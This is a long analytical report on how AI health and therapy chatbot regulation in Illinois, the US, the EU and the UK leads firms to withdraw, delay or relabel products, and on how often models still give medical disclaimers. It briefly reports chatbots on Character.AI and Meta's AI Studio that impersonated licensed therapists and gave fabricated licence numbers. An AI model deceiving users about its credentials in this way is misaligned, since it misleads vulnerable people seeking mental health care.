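# When strict AI rules make developers withdraw, and what happens to safety

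## Why an AI product leaves a market and what can take its place

Slingshot AI has marketed its mental health chatbot, Ash, as the "first AI designed for therapy". In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional, and people in the state who tried to set up an Ash profile saw a pop-up that said "In the meantime, we've decided not to operate in Illinois", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people also use to talk through their troubles, stayed available there.

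Withdrawal is a firm's decision to end, delay, restrict or relabel a product so that it no longer falls under a rule. Governments that regulate AI strictly should expect some withdrawals. Whether a withdrawal makes people safer depends on what users do next and how good any substitute is. Most of the direct evidence comes from health and therapy tools and from product launches in the EU and the UK.

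### Forms of withdrawal

The easiest kind of withdrawal to see is leaving a jurisdiction. OpenEvidence, a search and chat tool that doctors use to look up medical research, ended access in the UK and the EU in April 2026. It cited "regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" in its notice to users, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. Closing a product goes further, because nobody anywhere can then use it. Woebot Health, whose therapy chatbot dated from 2017, told users that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

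Late launches and missing features are harder to spot, since nothing disappears. At the start of 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a space inside ChatGPT for health questions that can draw on a user's medical records. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the UK and the EU would have to wait while it worked through additional compliance measures. A week earlier, a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, *ChatGPT Health* (2026), had described the gap in the UK more narrowly, as a missing option to link records. The same launch can therefore be recorded as a delay in one account and a missing feature in another, so anyone counting withdrawals has to check which happened.

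A firm can also keep a product but restrict who may use it, for example by offering it only to licensed clinicians. The cheapest option is probably to relabel the product. Earkick, a mental health app, described its chatbot as "Your empathetic AI counselor" until late September 2025, then changed the description to "chatbot for self care". Shastri (2025) recorded the new wording in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* and mentioned no change to the software.

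### What the product is for, and who answers for it

Relabelling can work because product law often depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares for it ("intended use" in US law). Makers sometimes describe the same product differently to different audiences. In slides on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Slingshot AI presented Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles like stress, a more modest claim than "designed for therapy". But the maker's description does not always determine whether a product is regulated. According to a commentary on ChatGPT Health from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, a manufacturer's claims about intended use are not enough to escape FDA regulation.

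A purpose-built tool is an AI product that a firm designs and offers for one regulated use, such as Ash for therapy or OpenEvidence for clinical decision support. A general-purpose tool, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is one that a firm offers for many uses and that people also use for regulated purposes. If someone types the same sentence about a panic attack into Ash and ChatGPT, a rule that depends on intended purpose may cover only the conversation with Ash.

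Displacement is the movement of users from a withdrawn product to something else, such as a general chatbot, a rival app or a human therapist, or to no help at all. Accountability means the duties and consequences a provider faces when its tool does harm: testing, incident reporting, recall, liability and regulatory penalties. A firm can have a lot of accountability for one use of its product and very little for another.

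### How a firm decides

A firm that weighs up a market compares what it expects to earn there with what the rule will cost it. In rough form, it stays if

*R > C + L + U*

where *R* is expected revenue net of running costs, *C* the cost of compliance, *L* expected liability (the chance of a successful claim or penalty times its size) and *U* the cost of not knowing what the law requires.

Founders complain most openly about compliance cost. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, as Aguilar (2025) reported for the health news site STAT. Expected liability is harder to estimate. In 2026, many US states considered bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that none had passed by mid-year, so firms have to guess how courts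 will apply older law.

The Illinois statute shows how large the uncertainty term can get. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation but does not define what counts as one violation. An Ash user wrote in an opinion piece for the Illinois outlet Cities 92.9 that about 1,500 residents had used the app. Slingshot AI would owe at most $10,000 if the regulator treated the whole service as one violation, but up to $15 million if it counted each user. The regulator has to scale penalties to the degree of harm, so the higher figure is unlikely, but a cautious lawyer will still mention it. It is also unclear how a product could comply. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in the Daily Herald whether a disclaimer (a statement that a tool is not professional advice,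 or not meant for a given use) would be enough. Firms have responded to the law differently. Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called it "very muddy" and kept the app open in Illinois, while Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the state.

Investors also weigh legal risk. Yara AI, a therapy start-up with less than $1 million in funds and users in the "low thousands", closed in November 2025. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood gave safety as the reason. In *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025), he also said the Illinois law had made fundraising harder, because the company would have to prove it was not going to "sleepwalk into liability". But Yara had run out of money in July, before the governor signed the law on 1 August, so the law may have been one of several burdens but was hardly the decisive one.

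A firm can also delay its launch, which is sometimes a good choice. Waiting a year defers the compliance cost, and by then the law may be clearer or less demanding.

### Why a fixed cost drives out the specialist

In a hypothetical example, a state requires every AI product that offers mental health support to pass a safety evaluation costing $2 million a year, however many people use the product. A firm earns $40 a year from each user after running costs. The example ignores liability and uncertainty.

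| | Specialist | General provider |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the state | 20,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Earnings before the rule | $800,000 | $200,000,000 |
| Cost of the evaluation | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost per user | $100 | $0.40 |
| Result of staying | loses $1,200,000 | earns $198,000,000 |

The specialist leaves and the general provider stays, because a firm needs at least 50,000 users to cover the rule's cost ($2 million divided by $40 per user). The calculation doesn't include safety, so the specialist would have to leave even if it had the better product. If the rule cost each firm $10 per user instead, the specialist would keep $600,000 a year and both would stay.

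In the table, the general provider must either pay or leave the state entirely. In practice a rule may apply only to a separate health feature, and then the firm compares the $2 million with what that feature alone brings in. With these numbers, keeping the feature makes financial sense only if more than 50,000 users, or 1 percent of the firm's base, would leave without it. If fewer would leave, the firm drops the feature and keeps the chatbot, and people go on asking the chatbot about their health. If the rule applies only to products whose makers declare them to be for therapy, the general provider pays nothing.

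### The rules that recur

In the United States, the FDA treats software as a medical device when its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and many devices need its authorisation before sale. State chatbot laws are newer and vary widely. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though it uses "ban" loosely. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), Vermont prohibits AI systems from delivering mental health services independently, and Tennessee prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Other states allow the products with conditions. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) explains that Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose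 that they are AI and limits what suppliers do with users' data, while New York requires companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis line. *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) counts fourteen states that passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of the year.

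EU medical device law consists mainly of the Medical Devices Regulation and a sister regulation on diagnostic tests. Makers must show that a device, including software, meets safety and performance requirements before they sell it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026) reported in January that the EU had proposed substantial amendments to both regulations, with new rules for software. The EU AI Act adds duties that grow with the risk of the use. A later issue, Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026), reported that by June negotiators had a provisional deal to defer some of the Act's key obligations and clarify how it overlaps with sector law. Changes like this reward firms that wait. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how firms handle personal data in the EU, with stricter conditions for health data, and the UK has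 its own version. The GDPR applies whatever a product's declared purpose, so calling a counsellor a self-care bot does not exempt a firm.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its public advice on mental health apps, reproduced in NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, separates general wellbeing support from claims to diagnose, treat or manage a condition. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme on AI medical devices. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop the agency held in February 2026 on how wide a device's intended purpose should be.

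### Two rival expectations

Supporters of strict rules expect withdrawal to remove unsafe products, which is the rules' purpose. Illinois lawmakers acted because firms were marketing chatbots as virtual therapists "without any medical training or regulation", the law professor Sara Gerke said in *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, published by IGPA, a University of Illinois policy institute. The Consumer Federation of America, which applauded the law, had complained to regulators about chatbot characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that impersonated licensed therapists and gave out fabricated licence numbers. Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers said the state would quickly close a shop whose owner falsely claimed to be a clinical social worker. That closure would not be a failure just because some customers then asked a friend for advice. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological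 Association has said that the danger lies in implying expertise "that isn't really there". A general chatbot that doesn't claim to be a therapist implies less of it, which counts in the rule's favour even if every user moves to ChatGPT.

Critics expect the same withdrawal to move risky use to tools whose makers have few or no duties for that use. Ash's message to Illinois users said that the law left "unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm". This argument holds only if people still want help after the product goes, they turn to a general chatbot rather than a professional or a better app, and that chatbot is worse for them, or its maker less accountable, than what they had before. Stephan says that demand will persist because millions of people use these tools and are "not going back". Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*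 pointed out that the law does not penalise individuals who take their troubles to a general chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist whose lab tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot in a randomised trial, adds that Illinois gave careful developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective.

Existing laws can still apply to general-purpose tools. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under its medical licensing law, after an investigator found a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist. But some of the gaps in newer laws are deliberate. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to get state safety rules written to exempt some of their key products.

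Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Slingshot AI and Earkick want to keep their customers, and Jacobson's lab develops a therapy chatbot. Hillman's association represents social workers, some of whom provide the therapy that the Illinois law reserves for licensed people. Both sides' expectations can also come true, since the same rule might remove bots with invented licence numbers and a decent app from a state.

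### The questions an assessor must answer

The order matters because an early mistake undermines the later steps. There is little point in tracing the users of a product that would have closed anyway, or in blaming a rule that never applied to the product.

1. Which products and uses does the rule cover, and could a firm escape it by changing a label or adding a disclaimer?
2. Which firms withdrew, in what form, and would they have done so without the rule?
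3. Where did their users go, counting those who ended up with no help?
4. For the use in question, how safe are the tools that left compared with the tools that people turned to, and who is accountable for each?
5. Do the safety gains from the rule outweigh the added harm among displaced users?
6. Which changes to the rule would keep the gains and reduce that harm: duties on general-purpose tools, easier entry for careful specialists, or obligations on firms that leave?

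## How disclaimers and "not for clinical use" labels keep products outside the rules

Whether a law covers a health chatbot usually depends on the chatbot's purpose, which the maker is the first to state. A firm that wants to avoid a rule can change the stated purpose without changing the software. Whether this works depends on the law's wording and on how far the regulator will look beyond the firm's description.

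Earkick has changed its answer more than once. Its co-founder Karin Andrea Stephan didn't mind users calling the app a form of therapy, but "we don't want to go out there and tout it", she said in Gulf Today's *AI chatbots are here to help with your mental health* (2024). The company's website denied offering medical care, diagnosis or treatment. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School thought a worried firm should be blunter and tell users "this is just for fun", according to the South China Morning Post's *AI-based chatbots offer a new form of mental health help*. Then users began writing "therapist" in their reviews, and the company took up the word so that the app would show up in searches, as Shastri reported. By late September 2025 the "empathetic AI counselor" had become a "chatbot for self care". In its App Store listing, Earkick has since called the panda a "Self Care AI Coach" and a "pet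 companion", with tools for tracking mood and anxiety. (The app later disappeared from at least one app store, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*.)

The company used clinical words to attract search traffic, then moved away from them within two months of the Illinois ban on AI therapy. The timing suggests a legal motive, though Stephan's published remarks don't give one. The legal benefit of the new wording differs from one law to another.

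### The two American exits

In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Two of these exclusions matter for chatbots: software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and software that supports doctors' decisions. On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) pointed out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did so without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

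The lifestyle route is the one a self-care app would take. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a maker works through three questions:

1. Does the product make only general claims, about matters such as stress, sleep or self-esteem, with no reference to a disease? If so, go to question 3.
2. If it does refer to a disease, does it claim only that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" one, and do medical sources generally accept the link?
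3. Is the product low-risk? It must not be invasive or implanted, or use a technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.

A few words can separate a permitted claim from a forbidden one. A firm may offer to help people "manage stress" but may not claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. It may, however, offer software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and add that such habits "may help living well with anxiety". With that wording, the firm could keep most of its intended customers.

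If a product passes, the FDA does not intend to check whether it is a device, or to apply the rules on registration, premarket review, manufacturing quality and adverse event reporting. These rules contain most of the duties that hold device makers accountable, and a firm with a low-risk product can avoid them by keeping its claims modest enough. The agency adds that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

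Some claims keep software outside the FDA's rules more securely than others. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* separates software unrelated to disease, which the statute excludes, from software with disease-related wellness claims, which the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against. The agency could reverse that choice with new guidance, but Congress would have to change the law to bring in the excluded software.

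A chatbot's case for staying outside the rules is weakest on whether it is low risk. The FDA's examples of products that are not low risk are sunlamps, implants, lasers and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity, and none is a chatbot. Someone could argue that software that talks to suicidal people needs specific controls as much as a sunlamp does, but the guidance leaves that open.

The other exit is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional to diagnose or treat. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA text, sets out four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

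1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers fails the third condition, whatever disclaimer it carries. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing device policies still apply to such tools. So a search tool for doctors, like OpenEvidence, might qualify, but a chatbot giving the same answer to a patient would not.

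The main change in 2026 concerned software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still regards this as a device function, but it will not enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking and blood tests can escape enforcement, but the same software predicting a heart attack in the next 24 hours still can't, because a hurried doctor is more likely to follow its output.

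A wellness product is most likely to stay outside the rules if its maker says little about disease, while a decision support tool has to disclose a good deal. The FDA recommends a plain account of how the developer built the algorithm, what data it used and how well it performed in validation studies. A line telling doctors to use their own judgement is unlikely to be enough on its own. The more detailed label is probably the better one to encourage, because it gives people information they can check.

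### When the FDA may look past a label

US law does not leave intended use entirely to the maker. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to "objective intent", which regulators can infer from a firm's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. They can also point to a use that the firm knows about, even if it neither labels nor advertises the product for that use.

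When the FDA last revised this rule, some commenters wanted it to count only promotional claims as evidence of intended use. The agency refused, and its reply in the Federal Register (2021) lists cases that relied on other evidence. Some sellers had labelled synthetic marijuana as incense "not for human consumption", and others had sold cheap substitutes for prescription drugs such as Viagra and Botox under labels that included "for research only". Balloons of laughing gas sold outside a rock concert had no label, and the court thought the lack of one might even strengthen the evidence of intent. The FDA argued that if only claims counted, a seller could escape the law by leaving them out or by lying.

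The case closest to consumer software involves Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband. In July 2025 the FDA objected to a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature and attached disclaimers. In its warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA answered that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the disclaimers could not outweigh the design. It also had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising* objected that intended use had long depended on the seller's claims and that the letter reversed that precedent.

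The dispute ended in Whoop's favour. The January 2026 guidance allows wellness products to show blood pressure if the maker has validated the numbers and makes no medical claims. It gives the example of a wearable for elite athletes whose maker disclaims any diagnostic use, which the FDA accepts as a wellness product. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that in mid-2026 the agency told Whoop it would not enforce the device rules against the modified feature. The feature had stayed on the market throughout the dispute. Whoop had changed both the product and its labelling before the decision, and the FDA had changed its policy, so it is unclear how much the new label contributed.

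In principle, the FDA could use the same reasoning against a general chatbot. OpenAI knows that many people ask ChatGPT about their health. The federal rule protects a firm that merely knows people use its device for an unapproved purpose, but only if the device is already authorised or exempt and the users are health care providers. A consumer chatbot meets neither condition. Still, such a case would be hard to win. The sellers in the drug cases ran narrow businesses and knew what their customers wanted, while people also use a general assistant to write emails and fix spreadsheets.

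### Declared purpose in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation relies more heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulation defines intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Its recitals, which explain the law's aims, exclude from device law general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and software meant for lifestyle and wellbeing.

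The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion under the older directive. In *Brain Products* (2012), a company complained that a competitor was selling a system for recording brain activity without certifying it as a medical device. The competitor did not intend the system for medical use, and the court held that a product of this kind is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. A European regulator can still disregard a disclaimer that the firm's advertising contradicts, because the definition of intended purpose covers advertising, and the regulation separately forbids misleading claims about a device. How customers use the product is much weaker evidence for a European regulator than it would be in the United States.

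Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a medical AI product is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. A product whose declared purpose keeps it outside device law therefore also avoids the Act's high-risk duties for medical products.

Article 25 covers cases where someone other than the developer changes an AI system's purpose. Suppose a start-up takes a general chatbot that nobody has classed as high-risk and sells it as a tool for diagnosing depression. The start-up replaces the original developer as the provider of that system and takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The developer must normally cooperate and hand over technical information, but it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The start-up still has to prove the safety of a model it didn't build.

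The article doesn't help when a patient types symptoms into the chatbot at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the patient takes on no duties, and the developer has not declared a medical purpose. Yet the chatbot may give the same answer that the start-up would have had to test.

An earlier draft of the AI Act would have given labels more power. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a text that applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, it failed if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and a provider that learned of misuse had to act against it. The final Act dropped this exemption and gave providers of general-purpose models their own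 duties, which they can't avoid by excluding uses in their instructions. But those duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the largest models, systemic risks, and they don't amount to a clinical test of health answers.

In the UK, too, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in labels, instructions and promotional material. In 2023 the MHRA said that a language model is likely to be a device if its developer builds it for medical purposes or directs it towards them, and unlikely to be one if it is a general model and its developer makes no medical claims. The agency made a similar distinction in its 2026 advice to people who use mental health apps. Adding a special health feature can bring a general product closer to being a device. OpenAI stated that ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but lawyers and journalists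 still discussed whether the MHRA would regulate it as a device.

### The Illinois exemption

Illinois instead relied on the licensing of therapists. The state forbids anyone to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" is broad, and many meditation apps claim to improve mental health.

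Firms can avoid the rules through an exemption for publicly available self-help and educational material, provided that it does "not purport to offer therapy". A product has to meet both conditions. Earkick's new description addresses the second, since "self care" claims less than "counselor". It is less clear that its panda chatbot counts as self-help material. A book obviously does, and a fixed set of breathing exercises probably does, but a chatbot that remembers a user's argument from last week and asks about it is closer to what a therapist does.

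The ban covers providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a regulator could argue that the conversations themselves are therapy, whatever the app store listing calls them. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the law, told Shastri that the goal was to make sure only licensed therapists do therapy. He added that "Therapy is more than just word exchanges", a remark that a chatbot company's lawyer might cite to argue that its product's conversations are not therapy.

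### One answer under three descriptions

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have woken at night with a racing heart for two weeks and now dread going to work. The chatbot replies that this sounds like anxiety, talks them through a breathing exercise, suggests writing down their worst fear and testing it against the facts, and advises them to see a doctor if it continues. Three firms sell this same chatbot. One calls it an AI therapist that treats anxiety, another calls it a self-care companion for everyday stress, and the third calls it a general assistant.

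| | AI therapist | Self-care companion | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | A device, which usually needs FDA authorisation before sale | Outside device rules if low-risk and only wellness claims | No device duties from the declared use, though the FDA could argue from design or known use |
| EU device law | A device, probably in a class that needs an outside assessor | Not a device if every claim stays with wellbeing | Not a device |
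| EU AI Act | High-risk if device law requires an outside assessor | Firm must make clear that users are dealing with an AI | The same, plus separate duties for the model's developer |
| UK device law | A device, which the firm must register and show to be compliant | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Illinois | Prohibited unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Allowed if it counts as self-help material and does not purport to be therapy | Probably allowed, with the same doubt about what the conversations amount to |

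Nearly all the compliance work falls on the firm in the therapist column. Before launch, it may have to run a clinical study, set up a quality system and plan how to report incidents, and in Illinois it can't offer the product by itself at all. The other two firms can send the user the same reply immediately. Earkick's old wording, "empathetic AI counselor", named no disorder, so it would have fitted the FDA's wellness category better than the wording in the first column. Its relabelling probably mattered more in Illinois, where counselling is a licensed occupation, than under the FDA's rules.

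The companion's position is the least stable of the three, because the software's replies may not match its description. The reply above, for example, names anxiety. In a passage about products that take readings from the body, the FDA lists features of a product's interface, functions or advertising that end wellness status, including references to specific diseases and prompts that recommend specific clinical action. If the agency applied that list to chatbots, most of them would lose wellness status as soon as a user asked about depression. Companies might also prefer a bot that offers another breathing exercise to one that recognises a crisis and tells the user exactly what care to seek, because the second looks more medical. The FDA does allow wellness products to suggest that an evaluation by a professional may help, provided they don't name a condition or recommend a treatment.

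### How often chatbots still give disclaimers

The disclaimers discussed so far appear in product descriptions and legal documents. Users are more likely to notice a disclaimer in the answer itself, but those have become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The questions came from common internet searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. The images were 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Each model received every item it could handle three times.

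The share of answers to the questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for the 2024 models and 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. For images, the reported average fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

The 2022 figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached disclaimers to 80.7 percent of mental health answers but only 0.3 percent of answers about medication. The team ran all its tests between February and April 2025, so the years refer to when each model came out. The 2025 image average is also odd, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the mammograms and skin photographs, and a simple average across that year's four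 models comes to about 10 percent. The decline holds up either way, but "almost none" describes the text answers better than the image answers.

The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't give medical advice, so "Please see your doctor" did not count. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, included such referrals and got what looks like the opposite result. In July 2025, four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3) each answered 227 real patient queries. About 97 percent of the 908 responses advised the user to consult a professional, and fewer than 1 percent contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer.

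In that study, a doctor and a psychologist sorted the queries by urgency, and all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. DeepSeek-V3 told users plainly to see a professional, or to do so urgently, in 74 percent of its answers, compared with 88 or 89 percent for the others. GPT-4o did most of the rating, including of its own answers, and its agreement with human doctors ranged from moderate to substantial. All the queries came from people seeking guidance on undiagnosed symptoms, which is where one would most expect a referral.

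The two results are consistent, because by 2025 the models had mostly stopped saying "I am not a doctor" but still said "see a doctor". The advice to see a doctor is more useful to a user with chest pain, but the disclaimer is what matters to a lawyer who has to show that a product isn't meant for medical use. Neither study includes the models in use at the end of 2026.

### Whether users take notice

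Experiments on the effect of disclaimers are few and point in different directions, as two that Reis reviews show. Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) studied notices such as "Always check important information!" on AI-generated content, and that line of work suggests that a disclaimer alone may hardly change what people think or do. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested voice assistants that gave medical information, and there a disclaimer made people significantly more likely to get in touch with a health professional. The form of the warning may explain part of the difference, since a spoken warning at the moment of advice is harder to ignore than a grey line under a text box. Another experiment that Reis cites found that people judged medical advice more critically when a label attributed it to AI, even though the text was the same.

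A disclaimer can satisfy a lawyer without protecting users. Before crediting one as a safety measure, a regulator could ask the firm for evidence that it changes behaviour. If the firm has none, the disclaimer mainly shifts responsibility.

### Models labelled for research, or not for high-stakes use

Labels don't control what a model produces, either. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 would stay within the FDA's conditions for exempt decision support. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model for this purpose. Even when the prompt included the agency's criteria and instructed the models to stay within them, they gave specific diagnoses and treatment instructions in emergencies, which the FDA treats as a device function.

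Professionals don't always follow the labels. OpenAI advised against using Whisper, its speech recognition model, in "high-risk domains". In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a transcription tool from the company Nabla that was built on Whisper, and that Whisper sometimes invented text nobody had spoken. Nabla had adapted the model for medical language, and a tool that writes up consultations is not a diagnostic device, but OpenAI's warning still did little to keep the model out of hospitals. Good counts of clinical use are harder to find for models that developers release strictly for research.

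A "research only" label affects who is responsible for clinical use. Under the US rule, a seller who intends a product for a different use from its original maker's must supply labelling for the new use. Article 25 of the AI Act similarly moves responsibility to the firm that gives the product its medical purpose. This works reasonably well when there is such a firm. But if a doctor opens a research model in a browser, there is no intermediary, and the developer can point to its label.

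### Whether regulation produces disclaimers

Disclaimers nearly vanished from chatbots' answers as governments paid more attention to AI. Critics of strict rules sometimes argue that firms respond with disclaimers instead of safety work, but if that were the full explanation, disclaimers should have become more common.

But a product's intended purpose depends on its labels, instructions, advertising and sometimes its design, so a chatbot's answers are a poor place to look for a legal defence. A firm can exclude medical use in its terms and leave that exclusion out of the chatbot's answers. OpenAI did something like this. Its usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, while its models went on answering medical questions. Whoop's disclaimers and Earkick's self-care label were also part of how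 those firms presented their products. A firm may even have a commercial reason to do this, since a reminder in every answer annoys users and a paragraph in the terms doesn't.

Sharma and colleagues finished testing in April 2025 and Reis collected responses on 5 July, so neither study could have detected a response to the ban Illinois passed in August. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Developers may therefore have dropped the warnings as performance improved, but the team could not observe how the companies made their decisions.

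A better test would be to ask the same consumer apps the same questions in Illinois and in a neighbouring state without such a law, before and after the Illinois law takes effect, and to save the store listings and terms of use each time. The Earkick and Whoop cases suggest that most of the changes would appear in the listings.

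## Testing whether a rule caused a missing or late launch: the EU and UK record

Firms that launch late in Europe, or never, usually have more than one reason, and a regulator who wants to know a rule's effect has to separate them. The obvious first step is to compare places with and without the rule. The largest such comparison is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers took the US release as the baseline, checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

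### What a launch gap measures

The quantity a regulator wants is

*delay caused by the rule = actual EU launch date − EU launch date without the rule*

Nobody can observe when a firm would have launched in the EU or UK without the rule, so the US launch date stands in for that date. This works if the firm would otherwise have launched there on the same day as in the US, which American companies don't always do.

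In an invented case, a company launches a product in the EU 90 days after launching it in the US. Its lawyers needed all 90 days to deal with the GDPR, and its engineers needed 40 days to add French and German. The two teams worked at the same time, so without the GDPR the product would have launched after 40 days, and the rule caused 50 days of delay. If the lawyers had instead needed 40 days and the engineers 90, the rule would have caused no delay, even though the company could truthfully say that it had spent weeks on the GDPR.

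Four questions help to estimate the missing date:

1. Did the rule apply to the product, and did the firm know about it when it decided?
2. Did the firm launch on time somewhere the rule doesn't reach, or launch a similar product in the same place that the rule doesn't cover?
3. Would something else, such as missing languages or a shortage of computing power, have held the launch back just as long?
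4. When the product finally arrived, what had changed: the rule, the regulator's reading of it, or the product?

The firm's own explanation is evidence too, but it is the easiest kind to produce, so it shouldn't settle the matter alone.

### The 375 releases

The four companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the US. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, including limited computing power, missing languages and products that weren't ready, and the remaining three were in neither group.

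The 68 cases probably count the two markets separately, because 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, which add up to roughly 68. If so, a model that came late to both markets is counted twice, and the 56 cases cover fewer than 56 models.

Meta stands out, with about 26 percent of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. Its high rate can raise the average considerably. If Meta had made a quarter of all the releases, for example, it would account for about 24 of the 41 EU cases, and the combined rate for the other three companies would be about 6 percent. The 11 percent average may therefore be a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic will do.

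The overall rate also counts a minor model the same as the best one available. Europe's record looks better when only the best models are counted. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. EU users waited once, for 71 days in 2024, to use Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, although EU developers could build the model into their own software from the first day. The 71 days understate how long EU users went without the app, because the count restarts with each new model. Anthropic had opened the app in the US and the UK in July 2023 but offered no version of it in the EU until the 71 days ended.

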